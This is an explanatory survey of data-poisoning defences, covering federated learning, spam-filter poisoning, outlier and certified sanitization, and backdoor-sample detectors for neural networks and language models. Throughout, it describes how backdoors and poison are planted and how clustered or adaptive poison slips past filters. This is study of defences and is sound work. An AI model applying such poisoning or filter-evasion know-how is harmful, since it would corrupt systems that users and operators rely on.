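# Defending AI training against poisoned data: checks at the server and protection by clients and data contributors

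## Who holds the training data and who can check it

Data poisoning means planting samples in a model's training data so that the trained model misbehaves. The samples may be emails, photographs, web pages or medical records. The attacker needs only a way to add material to the training data, not access to the model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first known attack to 2006, against a system that wrote signatures for detecting computer worms. Later attacks targeted spam filters, and then image classifiers, malware scanners and large language models.

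Most of the disagreement about defences is about who should carry them out. The server, the party that trains the model or combines other parties' training results, can search for poison if it can see the data. Often it cannot see the data, or it can read every sample but does not know who wrote it. Contributors, the people and organisations that supply the data, know more about their own samples but nothing about anyone else's, and a few of them may be the attackers.

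### How a model learns from poison

A model is in effect a very large formula with adjustable numbers, its parameters, written $w$ for short. For each training sample $i$ a loss function gives a number $f_i(w)$, which is large when the model gets that sample wrong. Training looks for the parameters that make the average loss over all $n$ samples as small as possible:

$$\min_{w}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i(w)$$

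The training program lowers the model's loss in small steps. At each step, it takes a new batch of samples, works out which slight change in the parameters would lower the loss on them fastest, and makes that change.

This procedure does not separate true samples from false ones. A photograph of a car labelled "bird" enters the average like any other sample and shifts the parameters slightly towards classifying the car as a bird. The harm depends mostly on whether the clean samples shift the parameters in the opposite direction.

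If an attacker puts wrong labels on samples at random, those labels conflict with the correct ones and the model becomes somewhat worse at everything, which is general damage. An attacker may instead want a targeted error, where the model gets one particular input wrong, such as one malware file, and handles the rest normally. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of training images of green cars that carry a small visual mark and the label "bird". The trained model recognises ordinary green cars but classifies a green car as a bird once someone adds the mark. Clean images do not contain the mark, so training on them does not correct the error, and the model can learn the backdoor with almost no loss of accuracy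 on other inputs.

A small experiment by Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, compares random wrong labels with a backdoor. They trained three simple classifiers on 8,000 images of handwritten digits and on 8,000 images of clothing, after poisoning 5, 10 or 20% of the images. With random wrong labels on 20% of the digits, the accuracy of logistic regression fell from 90% to 83%. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, lost less than one point, so even general damage is not always easy to see. With a backdoor triggered by a small white square in the corner of the image, accuracy on clean digits changed by no more than about 1.2 points, yet the models gave the attacker's answer on 97 to 100% of the test images that carried the square. The models were very simple, the trigger was crude and much of the data was poisoned,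 so these percentages should not be applied to modern systems. But a modern model with a working backdoor can also score almost as well on clean test data as a model without one.

According to NIST, operators who monitor ordinary performance metrics will usually notice poisoning that degrades a model's overall performance, though perhaps late. It calls targeted poisoning notoriously hard to defend against.

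Papers use different terms for the types of attack, which causes some confusion. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) distinguishes untargeted, targeted and backdoor attacks, whereas Avent and colleagues use "targeted" and "backdoor" for the same thing. They also point out that the attack goals overlap, since an attack on a feature that occurs in every test example does general damage, whatever the attacker intended.

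### What the server sees

In the oldest arrangement, contributors hand over their data and the server keeps it all in one pool. A mail provider that trains a spam filter on its users' messages works this way. The server can open any sample, compare it with any other, delete it and train again. Outsiders can still add poisoned data, because the server depends on contributors for its samples. NIST lists three real cases, all involving systems that kept learning from incoming data. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from Twitter users in 2016, and the company took it down within a day. Senders fed millions of emails to Gmail to try to spoil its spam filter. Someone submitted altered ransomware samples to the scanning service VirusTotal so that it would misclassify the whole family.

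In federated learning, the participating devices or organisations, called clients, keep their own data instead of pooling it. They compute changes to a shared model on their own machines and send only those changes to the server. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind, because what people type and photograph is good training data but private. Google has since used the method for its Gboard keyboard, and Apple has used it to recognise "Hey Siri". Hospitals and banks, which are often not allowed to share records, have also taken an interest.

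Keeping training data private also prevents a federated server from inspecting it directly. Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues (2026) note in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* that the classical defences depend on such inspection. The server can also miss accidental faults. Avent and colleagues observe that if an error in an app inverts the colours of every image before training, the server has no direct way of finding out.

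How much this matters depends on who the clients are. If they are phones, there may be anywhere from a million to ten billion of them. The server normally cannot address a particular phone, and each will probably take part only once in a training task, so the server has no record of its past behavior. A single bad phone has very little influence. In a federation of, for example, ten hospitals, the server can identify every member and receives updates from all of them in each round, and a single bad member may have enormous influence.

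Developers build most large language models from scraped web data. The server holds every sample, as it does in the pool, but the people who wrote the pages never agreed to take part, and most do not know that they have. The server cannot ask them to run a check, cannot exclude them for bad conduct, and often cannot tell who they are. It can therefore read all the text but knows almost nothing about where it came from, which is roughly the reverse of its position in a federation of hospitals. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) notes that adversaries can easily alter parts of the public web.

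### One round of federated learning

Federated training proceeds in rounds, which all follow the same pattern. In the description by Avent and colleagues, the server first picks some clients from those available at that moment (a phone may have to be idle, plugged in and on free wi-fi). It sends them the current parameters $w_t$ and a training program. Client $k$ trains on its own $n_k$ samples, exactly as if it were alone in the world, and arrives at slightly different parameters $w_{t+1}^{k}$. It reports the difference, $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^{k} - w_t$, which is its model update. The server then averages the updates, giving more weight to clients with more samples, and adds the result to the shared model:

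$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n_{S_t}}\,\Delta_k$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of clients in the round and $n_{S_t}$ is the total number of samples they hold. This is the Federated Averaging rule of McMahan and colleagues, written in terms of updates. A typical project with phones uses 50 to 5,000 devices in each round and takes 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days.

A plain average of client updates, weighted by sample count, puts no limit on the influence of one client. Suppose three clients have 100, 300 and 600 samples, so their weights are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and their updates to one parameter are +0.2, +0.1 and −0.1. The server computes 0.02 + 0.03 − 0.06 and lowers the parameter by 0.01. If the smallest client reports +5 instead, the sum becomes 0.5 + 0.03 − 0.06 and the parameter rises by 0.47, even though that client holds only a tenth of the data. The server also has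 to trust the sample count $n_k$ that each client reports, since it never sees the samples.

A real update consists of millions of such numbers or more. The server can compare one client's numbers with another's, but an unusual update may come from an attacker or from an honest user who writes in a rare language. With secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of the updates, the server can't compare individual clients' updates at all.

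### Three dangers that call for different defences

Writers on data poisoning often use "the adversary" for at least three different situations without distinguishing them. A defence that works in one may be useless in another.

A malicious contributor intends harm and controls what it sends. In a pooled or scraped dataset, it sends samples. In federated learning, it can poison its own data and then train honestly on them, or it can skip training and write the update directly. Avent and colleagues treat poisoned data as a special case of poisoned updates, because bad data reach the server only through the update they produce, and they conjecture that writing the update directly is the stronger attack. One attacker can also pose as many clients. If the server asks a malicious contributor to run a filter on its own device, the contributor will skip the filter or ignore the result. The check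 therefore has to run outside the attacker's control, either at the server, at other clients, or inside hardware that can prove which program it ran.

An honest client may hold poisoned data without knowing it. A firm that collects example questions and answers from the internet to tune a shared language model can pick up a planted batch, and so can every other firm in the federation. *ProtegoFed* (2026) addresses this case. Excluding clients is a poor remedy here, because if most of them hold a little poison, no update stands out, and a server that did exclude every affected client might have few left. But honest clients can inspect their own samples, which the server cannot, and they have good reason to report what they find. This case got attention late. As of March 2026, *ProtegoFed* could find no sample-level backdoor defence designed for federated learning, so it took the filters for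 its comparisons from centralised training.

The server can also be a threat, since anyone who runs it or has broken into it can read whatever arrives and change the model at will. Wei and Liu (2024), in *Trustworthy Distributed AI Systems*, list poisoning as a threat at the server as well as at the client. Every server-side defence fails against such an attacker, who controls the defence itself. Avent and colleagues say that a compromised aggregator can easily mount both general and targeted attacks, but they leave it out of the rest of their discussion of poisoning, as does most of the literature. An "honest-but-curious" server is a milder threat. It follows the rules and poisons nothing, but it studies the updates to learn about people's data. It matters here because hiding the updates from a curious server also prevents an honest one from checking them for poison.

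### What "client-side defence" can mean

Surveys of federated learning commonly sort defences into server-side and client-side, as does *FedNIA* (2025), which proposes a server-side defence. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) classified the main methods by the point at which they act and found that most process updates at the server before averaging, while only three act during the clients' own training. *Fabricated Flips* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) argued for defending at the server because it receives all the updates and can resist general as well as targeted attacks, whereas the client-side methods of the time had shown success only against targeted ones.

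That comparison is less informative than it looks because "client-side" covers four activities that have little in common except that the server does not perform them.

Clients can clean their own data before training. This helps when an honest client has bad samples, but it doesn't stop a malicious client. A phone or a hospital also has to find the poison with only its own small collection of data to compare against.

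Clients can check one another's contributions. The server sends a proposed model, or some of the updates behind it, to several clients, who test what they receive on their own data and report whether it behaves properly. Their private data serve as a test set that the server could never assemble. The clients doing the checking do not need to trust the contributor, but they do have to trust one another, since a large enough group of attackers among them could approve a poisoned model or reject a sound one.

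Clients can also repair the shared model, either by training in a way that weakens a backdoor or by correcting their own copy after they receive it. A client that corrects its own copy doesn't rely on anyone else's honesty, so in principle it has some protection even against a dishonest server. But it needs its own clean data and enough computing power, and the correction doesn't change other clients' copies.

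Data contributors can also act before training, even if they never joined a federation. They can sign their data so that later users can verify where a sample came from and whether anyone has changed it. NIST recommends such provenance records as one of the protections against targeted poisoning. However, a signature doesn't show that data is safe to train on, because an attacker can sign poisoned data too. Contributors can also alter their data, either by adding random noise for privacy or by changing an image so that a model learns the wrong thing from it. An artist who changes an image this way is defending against the server's operator, but is also poisoning the operator's training data.

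### Counting what a detector finds

Almost every method in this field ends in a detector that flags some samples or updates as suspect. Measures of how well the detector works include recall, the share of poisoned items that it flags; the false-positive rate, the share of clean items that it flags by mistake; and precision, the share of flagged items that are poisoned.

The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the model does what the attacker wanted, so it measures the model rather than the detector. Khan and Abusaqer measured it by adding the trigger to test images from every class except the attacker's target class and counting how many the model assigned to the target class. For a language model, it is the share of answers that show the planted behaviour when the prompt contains the trigger. Papers on attacks that reduce overall accuracy sometimes use the same name for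 the fall in accuracy, as Huang and colleagues do, so figures from different papers may not be comparable. High recall does not guarantee a low attack success rate, because the few poisoned samples the detector misses may be enough for the attack to work.

Precision is the measure that most often disappoints, since it depends on how rare the poison is. Take a collection of 10 million documents with 250 poisoned ones among them, the number with which Souly and colleagues put a backdoor into language models of several sizes. Let the detector have a recall of 99% and a false-positive rate of 1%, which sounds excellent. It finds about 248 of the 250. It also flags 1% of the 9,999,750 clean documents, about 100,000 of them. Precision is therefore

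$$\frac{247.5}{247.5 + 99{,}997.5} \approx 0.25\%$$

or one poisoned document in about 400 flagged. Someone who gave each flagged document one minute would need some 1,670 hours, and might not recognise the poison on reaching it.

The same detector would look very good in a laboratory test where a larger share of the documents was poisoned. If 5% of the collection were poisoned, the mildest setting in the experiment by Khan and Abusaqer, it would catch 495,000 poisoned documents and raise 95,000 false alarms, a precision of 84%. To reach even 50% precision with 250 poisoned documents, it would have to wrongly flag no more than one in 40,000 clean documents.

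Whether false alarms matter depends on what the server does with them. A developer who can draw on the whole web can delete all 100,000 flagged documents unread and lose 1% of the collection. The deleted documents are probably not a random sample, since detectors tend to flag unusual documents, and some of those are rare rather than poisoned. In a federation, false alarms affect the people who contribute. A server that checks every update with a false-positive rate of 1% will wrongly flag an honest hospital about five times over 500 rounds.

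## Cleaning a dataset the operator holds, 2008 to 2018

Some of the earliest work on poisoned data concerned spam filters, which have to learn from mail that anyone can send. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) reports that in 2004 Stern, Mason and Shepherd of Dalhousie University added common English words to the spam they used to train and test a filter. Its precision fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another.

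*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) showed how effective a poisoning attack could be and proposed a defence. It studied SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads, in a hypothetical organisation that trains one filter on all its users' incoming mail and retrains it about once a week. The organisation holds every message and alone decides which ones to train on. The attacker can only send mail, which enters the training set labelled "spam".

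Attack emails can do harm even when they are correctly labeled as spam. SpamBayes scores each word from 0 to 1 by comparing how common it is in spam and in legitimate mail. Suppose the training set has 5,000 emails of each kind, and a client's surname appears in 10 legitimate emails and no spam. Its raw score is 0. If 101 attack emails containing the surname are added, it appears in 2% of the spam and 0.2% of the legitimate mail, and its score rises to 0.91. In one version of the attack, each email contained the 90,000 words most common in online discussions. When these emails made up 1% of the training set, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate messages. But at 2% of the training set, they contained over six times as many words as all the other mail combined, so an operator who checked message length might have noticed them.

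### Training with and without a suspect email

The defence, Reject On Negative Impact, measures what each email does to the filter. To test a candidate email $Q$, the operator

1. draws 20 messages to train on and 50 to test on from the mail already collected;
2. trains one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus $Q$;
3. counts the mistakes that each filter makes on the 50 test messages;
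4. repeats this for five separate draws and averages the difference;
5. leaves $Q$ out of the training set if it clearly makes the filter worse.

If $T_j$ is the small training set in draw $j$, and $e_j(T)$ is the number of mistakes on that draw's test messages after training on $T$, then

$$\text{impact}(Q)=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}\Big[e_j\big(T_j\cup\{Q\}\big)-e_j(T_j)\Big]$$

The training sets are tiny, so a single email can make a visible difference, which it would hardly do among 10,000.

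Nelson and colleagues tried this on 120 ordinary spam messages and on seven variants of the attack, with 15 trials of each. Every attack email reduced the number of legitimate messages that the filter recognised by at least 6.8 on average, out of roughly 25 in the test set, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. A threshold between the two figures caught every attack email without a false alarm. They called the experiment preliminary, and zero false alarms among only 120 messages is still compatible with a false-positive rate of about 2%.

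The method failed completely against a more selective attack. A dishonest contractor might send spam full of a competitor's names and products, so that the filter later hides the competitor's bid. With 300 such emails and an inbox of 5,000, an attacker who guessed only 30% of the words in the target message changed its classification 60% of the time. The attack affects a message that has not arrived yet, so testing on old messages doesn't reveal the damage.

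A member of the SpamBayes mailing list suggested adding the scheme to the program. Van Gasse (2008) replied, in *interesting paper*, that something like it was already an intuitive habit when training a filter by hand.

When a computer does the checking, most of the computation goes into retraining. Five extra training runs for each of 10,000 emails make 50,000 runs, which is manageable when each run only counts the words in 21 messages. Training a neural network takes far more computation. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018), calculated that they would have to train more than 50,000 networks to check one standard image collection at a single rejection threshold, and did not attempt it. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) also calls the method sample-inefficient. Later researchers reduced the computation by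 grouping samples by source and testing each group together.

Suciu and colleagues tested Reject On Negative Impact on two smaller systems, a detector of Android malware and a predictor of which software flaws attackers will exploit. They had built a targeted attack in which no single sample does much damage, and the method corrected none of the resulting errors. This test was harder than the original one, since they assumed that the operator had no clean messages or files to test on, and the program often ran out of time. They also tried measuring each sample's effect on the attacked input alone. That corrected 15% of the errors in the malware detector and 40% in the exploit predictor, but the operator must already know which input the attacker is targeting, and the exploit predictor lost a third of its overall performance.

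### Distance from the centre of a class

Discarding the samples that look least like the others takes less computation than retraining the model to test samples one by one. This approach assumes that poison resembling clean data will not change the model much, so an attacker has to use unusual samples.

To a classifier, a sample is a list of numbers $x$, such as the brightness of each pixel or the count of each word, together with a label $y$. The centre of a class, $\mu_y$, is the average of all the samples with that label. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied two filters that use these centres. The sphere filter keeps a sample if it lies within a set distance of its own class centre:

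$$\lVert x-\mu_y\rVert \le r_y$$

The slab filter measures distance only along the line that joins the two class centres, and discards a sample that lies too far from its own centre. Suppose the centre of the handwritten 7s is at (0, 0) and the centre of the 1s is at (10, 0). The sphere filter allows a distance of 6 in any direction, and the slab filter allows 3 along the line. A sample labelled "7" at (5, 2) is 5.4 from its centre, so the sphere filter keeps it, but the slab filter removes it because it is halfway to the 1s along the line. A sample labelled "7" at (0, 50) passes the slab filter but fails the sphere filter, which is why Steinhardt and colleagues used both.

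### A limit on what any attack can do

Testing a filter against known attacks tells the operator little about the next one. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore calculated an upper bound on the damage from every possible attack that adds a given amount of poison. Let $F$ be the set of samples that the filter lets through, and let $\varepsilon$ be the number of poisoned samples divided by the number $n$ of clean ones. With $f_i(w)$ again the loss on clean sample $i$, and $f(w;x,y)$ the loss on any other sample, they defined

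$$U(w)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i(w)+\varepsilon\max_{(x,y)\in F} f(w;x,y)$$

The sum is the average loss on the clean data. The other term is the most that the poison could add, if every poisoned sample sat at the permitted point with the greatest loss. Training finds the parameters with the lowest combined loss on clean and poisoned samples, so that loss cannot exceed $U(w)$ for any $w$. Because losses are never negative, the trained model's loss on the clean samples alone cannot exceed $U(w)$ either. The certificate is the smallest value of $U(w)$ that the operator can find. The search for it also produces a concrete attack, which shows how much of the damage allowed by the certificate is possible in practice.

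Two assumptions connect this bound to the model's performance on new data. The dataset must be large enough for the loss in training to be close to the loss in testing, and the clean samples that the filter throws away must not matter much to the model. The argument also needs training to find the best possible parameters. That holds for the linear classifiers in the paper, called support vector machines, but not for neural networks, where an attacker might steer training into a poor solution. (For those, other researchers began to look for traces of poison in the network's internal features.)

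The filters' protection depended heavily on the data. Steinhardt and colleagues first assumed that the operator knew the true class centres. With 30% poison added, the certificate limited the error to 7% on images of handwritten 1s and 7s, and to 10% on photographs of dogs and fish. No attack they tried raised the error above 4% on either. For a model classifying IMDB film reviews, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%. The reviews contain almost 90,000 different words, most of them irrelevant to whether a review is positive or negative. Each irrelevant word gives the attacker more room inside the sphere without moving the two classes further apart.

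A real operator doesn't know the true centres and has to calculate them from data that may contain poison. With up to 5% poison, Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify the two image collections. With 30%, the poisoned samples shifted the centres and turned the slab, so it let through samples it would otherwise have removed. The error on the digits reached 40%, far above the 7% limit certified for the true centres. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping (2020)* later similarly called outlier removal brittle because such filters depend on the training data or on a model trained from them.

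The certificate requires data known to be clean. Steinhardt and colleagues intended it for comparing filters at the design stage and said that it could not guarantee the performance of a deployed system.

### Poison that stays within the limits

A year later, the same researchers tried to defeat five such filters in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018). The five were the sphere and slab filters, one that discards samples far from their nearest neighbours, one that discards samples a trained model fits badly, and one that discards samples outside the main directions in which the data vary. Each filter removed the most unusual 5% of each class, and the attacker could add at most 3%. On the Enron collection of 4,137 training emails, the attacker could add about 124 poisoned emails, while each filter removed more than 200. A filter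 could have removed all the poison, yet the share of test emails the model misclassified rose from 3% to 24%.

The table gives the highest error that their attacks reached with 3% poison whichever of the filters the operator used.

| Data | Numbers per sample | Error without poison | Error with 3% poison |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 784 | 0.7% | almost unchanged |
| Dogs and fish | 2,048 | 1.3% | 8% |
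| Enron emails | 5,116 | 2.9% | 23.7% |
| IMDB reviews | 89,527 | 11.9% | 29.2% |

Older attacks, whose designers had not considered filters, all failed in the same tests. So the filters did stop an attacker who ignored them.

Part of the explanation is that the poisoned samples lay close together. The nearest-neighbour filter measures the distance from each sample to its fifth-nearest neighbour. This distance is large for a single strange email, but small for each of twenty that are almost identical, so they look normal however far the group lies from the clean mail. The filter that uses a trained model has a similar weakness. Fitting a hundred similar odd samples lowers the total loss much more than fitting one, so the model learns them and they no longer look badly fitted. A tight group can also pull one of the data's main directions towards itself. Removing exact duplicates would not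 help much, because the samples can differ slightly and still be close.

The poisoned samples passed the sphere and slab filters by staying within the permitted distance, at points where they all pushed the model in the same harmful direction. Grouping them didn't help them pass these filters, since 3% poison barely moves a class centre. But Koh and colleagues proved that, for these linear classifiers, grouping need not weaken the attack either. If the permitted region for each class is fixed and convex (the straight line between any two permitted points stays inside it), then whatever parameters an attacker can produce with many different samples, they can also produce with enough copies of just two, one per class.

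Poisoning 3% of the data can add 21 points of error because training programs minimise a smooth loss that has no upper limit, so a few samples with a very large loss can outweigh many ordinary ones. If training directly minimised the number of wrong answers, a fraction $\varepsilon$ of poison could add at most $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$ to the error on the training data, or about 3 points here. Training programs use the smoother loss because minimising the number of wrong answers is computationally very hard.

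These experiments favoured the attacker, who knew the clean training data, the test data and the operator's training method. When the operator used a different loss function from the one the attacker expected, the filter that relies on a trained model prevented much of the damage. The poisoned emails were also only word counts, which need not correspond to readable sentences, so a person might have recognised them as nonsense. Still, Koh and colleagues doubted that better outlier detectors would solve the problem. Even a perfect model of clean data can't always stop an attacker from adding too many samples of a plausible kind.

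### What the operator had to have

All these methods require the samples themselves, since the operator has to train on them, average them or measure the distances between them. The operator can fit the outlier filters to the whole collection without trusted data, but they work much less well if a large part of it is poisoned. The certificate needs clean data. Koh and colleagues say that Reject On Negative Impact also relies on trusted data, but the survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded (2022)* lists it among defences that need no clean validation set. The original procedure took its test messages from the ordinary mail pool, so the operator did not need a separate collection but had to assume that the pool was mostly sound.

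Koh and colleagues pointed out that a trusted clean set may be expensive or impossible to collect, and that an operator with a large one could train on it alone and ignore all other data. In 2018 it was still an open question whether an operator could use a small one to stop an attacker without also rejecting clean samples that look different. An attacker who poisons the trusted set also corrupts the standard the operator uses to judge the rest of the data. Even so, *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset (2022)* observed that many defences assumed the operator could obtain a trusted clean set.

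The operator's honesty received even less attention. Steinhardt and colleagues described poisoning as a game between two players, an attacker who adds samples and a defender who trains the model. That game leaves out the employees whose mail trains the filter in Nelson and colleagues' example. The scheme gives them no way to see which messages the operator rejected or to check that it ran the test.

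## Finding backdoored samples inside a trained network, 2018 to 2026

The filters that Steinhardt and colleagues studied compare samples in their raw form, pixel by pixel or word by word, so they can miss a small backdoor trigger. If an attacker changes one pixel in a photograph of an aeroplane, its distance from thousands of other photographs barely changes, because they already differ from it in almost every pixel. Retraining with and without a suspect sample, as Nelson and colleagues did with emails, doesn't reveal the backdoor either, because the operator has no test images that contain the trigger.

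In 2018 two groups of researchers began to examine what a network computes from each sample. A neural network processes an image in layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, called activations or features, and the last layer uses these to choose a label. If a single pixel can change the label, it must have a large effect on the features in the later layers, even though it barely changes the image. So the operator can train a network on the suspect data, then use its features to find the samples that caused the backdoor.

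### Two groups under one label

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) builds on the observation that a network can give two samples the same label for different reasons. For example, a backdoored network may label an ordinary sign "speed limit" because it has the features of speed-limit signs, and give a stop sign the same label because it has the features of stop signs plus a trigger sticker. To find such differences, the operator records the activations of the last hidden layer for every training sample, sorts the samples by label, and compresses each sample's activations to ten numbers. The k-means algorithm then divides the samples under each label into two groups of near neighbours.

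When 10% of each class of handwritten digits was poisoned, the method correctly sorted 99.97% of the images into poisoned and clean. Clustering the raw pixels sorted only 58.6% correctly, which is worse than calling every image clean. The method also made no mistakes on a set of traffic signs or a set of film reviews where the trigger was a made-up signature at the end of the text.

K-means produces two groups even when a class contains no poison, so the operator still has to decide whether either group is poisoned. The poisoned group is usually the smaller one, but size is not a reliable test. One class of traffic signs with 30% poison split 29 to 71, while a clean class of digits split 30 to 70. Training a new network without the suspect group and using it to classify that group was slower but worked better. The new network mostly gives clean images their existing labels, but it tends to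 classify stop signs with stickers as stop signs. Chen and colleagues divided the number of samples that kept their label by the number given the most common other label. The ratio was at most 0.13 for poisoned groups and at least 3.5 for clean ones.

Activation clustering needs no trusted clean set, and it also worked on varied classes. When Chen and colleagues merged the 7s, 8s and 9s into one class, it still correctly grouped about 99.9% of the images as poisoned or clean, rather than simply separating the 7s from the 8s. They explain that training doesn't require a network to distinguish digits that share a label, but does require it to distinguish stop signs from speed-limit signs. This suggests that the method should fail when the poisoned images really do belong to the class on their label, because they then have no features of another class for it to detect.

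### The direction of greatest variation

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, looked for a single direction in which poisoned samples differ from clean ones. Their operator needs an upper limit on the number of poisoned samples per class, and proceeds as follows:

1. Train a network on all the data.
2. For each label, take the features $R(x_i)$ of every sample and subtract their average $\bar R$, so that the features are centred on zero.
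3. Find the direction $v$ along which the centred features vary most, which mathematicians call the top singular vector.
4. Score each sample by its squared distance from the average along that direction:

$$\tau_i=\big((R(x_i)-\bar R)\cdot v\big)^2$$

5. Remove the samples with the highest scores, one and a half times as many as the upper limit on poison.
6. Train a new network from scratch on the rest.

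For example, suppose that samples have two features and a class has four clean samples at (0, 1), four at (0, −1) and two poisoned ones at (4, 0). The average is (0.8, 0). The samples vary more horizontally than vertically, so $v$ is the horizontal direction. Along $v$, each clean sample is 0.8 from the average and scores 0.64, while each poisoned sample is 3.2 away and scores 10.24. With an upper limit of two poisoned samples, the operator removes three samples, which are the two poisoned ones and one clean one.

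If the two poisoned samples are at (0.5, 0) instead, the greatest variation is vertical, between the two clean groups. The clean samples score 1 and the poisoned samples score 0, so the three samples the operator removes are all clean.

How far away the poison must be depends on how rare it is. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the class is poisoned and the average poisoned sample lies at a distance $d$ from the average clean one, the poison adds $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)d^2$ to the variance along the line between them. In the example that is 0.2 × 0.8 × 16 = 2.56, compared with a vertical variance of 0.8. If the same two poisoned samples at (4, 0) were among 198 clean ones, they would add only 0.16, the vertical variance would be 0.99, and the method would miss them. Tran and colleagues proved that it works whenever

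$$d^2\ \ge\ \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the largest variance that either kind of sample has in any direction. The condition is stricter than necessary, since the example at (4, 0) fails it and the method still works there. With 1% poison, it requires a distance of about 24 standard deviations.

The experiments used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. Each experiment added 250 or 500 mislabelled images to one class, with a coloured pixel or a small shape as the trigger. Before the defence, the attack success rate was between 74% and almost 100%. The method removed every poisoned image in about half of the main tests. In the worst one, it missed 57 of 250. After retraining, the attack success rate was within about one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data. The same calculation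 on raw pixels did not detect the poisoned images.

To get these results, the algorithm also removed many clean images. With a limit of 250, it removes 375 images from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in all, so its precision can't exceed 7%. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed, since CIFAR-10 has more images than the network needs. One of the paper's reviewers, whose comments NeurIPS (2018) published, remained concerned that the paper included no test of whether unusual but clean samples would mislead the algorithm.

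### When the features do not separate

Both methods assume that poisoned and clean samples have clearly different features. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) described an attack in which they don't. Its poisoned images show no trigger and look correctly labelled, unlike the mislabelled images with a visible trigger that Tran and colleagues had tested. The paper tested spectral signatures on 800 images, 100 of them poisoned. It gave the method an advantage by revealing which class contained the poison, and let it flag 135 images. A random choice of 135 would have caught about 17 poisoned images, but in most of the tests spectral signatures caught none, much as in the example with poison at (0.5, 0).

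Subtle triggers cause similar problems for clustering. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that the features do not separate well on CIFAR-10 when the trigger is a single pixel. Tran and colleagues had succeeded with single-pixel triggers on the same dataset, so detection also depends on how the operator searches the features.

SPECTRE, which Hayase and colleagues published in 2021, improves the search by rescaling the features before looking for an unusual direction. In the example with poison at (0.5, 0), the clean samples vary vertically but not horizontally, so even a small horizontal shift is suspicious. Rescaling each direction by the variation of the clean samples makes that shift stand out. However, the operator doesn't know the clean variation, and rescaling by the variation of all the samples would give every direction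 the same variation. SPECTRE therefore uses robust statistics, methods that estimate the variation of the majority even when a minority of the samples are bad.

In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (2023), Qi and colleagues questioned the basic assumption that poisoned and clean samples have separable features inside a trained network. They designed two attacks, Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend, to teach the network the backdoor while keeping the features of poisoned and clean samples mixed. Lin, Yu and colleagues later tested detection methods against both attacks on CIFAR-10 in *RPP* (2026). Spectral signatures detected 12% of the poisoned samples from Adap-Patch and 16% of those from Adap-Blend, while activation clustering detected 21% of each.

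Researchers have nevertheless kept using the 2018 methods. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applied spectral signatures to models that process code. Every attack it tried on these models had a 100% success rate, even with 1% of the training data poisoned. Individual clients can also run such detectors on their own data, but they have far fewer samples to compare.

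### Poison that the network learns first

Another group of methods detects poisoned samples by how quickly the network learns them. A trigger is often a simple pattern that always comes with the same label, whereas a network needs many varied photographs to learn what birds have in common. The loss therefore usually falls sooner on poisoned samples than on clean ones.

Anti-Backdoor Learning, published by Li and colleagues in 2021, trains a network for 20 passes over the data and sets aside the 1% of samples with the lowest loss. It continues training on the rest, then trains the network to misclassify the samples it set aside, which weakens the backdoor. However, a fixed share like 1% is only a guess, and some clean samples are also easy to learn, so they may be set aside too.

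Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, avoided the fixed share. Earlier methods often tried to train a good clean model from suspect data and then find the samples that didn't fit it. Zhao and Wressnegger argued that a very bad model is easier to train, so their method, HARVEY, trains a network to learn the backdoor and little else, then uses it to identify poisoned samples.

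HARVEY begins with an ordinary network, trained for 20 passes. The half of the data with the lowest loss becomes the first suspect set. A new network then trains on the suspect set and "unlearns" the other half, meaning that training raises its loss on those samples. This network sorts the whole collection again, the most suspicious half of the new suspect set becomes the training material for the next round, and the process repeats 20 times. The loss that HARVEY uses for sorting is

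$$\ell = C\,(1-p_y)$$

where $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives to the sample's label and $C$ is a constant. The threshold is $C/2$, so HARVEY suspects any sample to whose label the backdoored network gives a probability above one half.

After so many rounds, the network gives the attacker's label to almost every image, including clean images that belong to that class. The operator therefore uses the network from the first round, which can still classify ordinary images with some accuracy, to pick those clean images out of the suspect set. The operator then trains the final model on all the samples that HARVEY classifies as clean.

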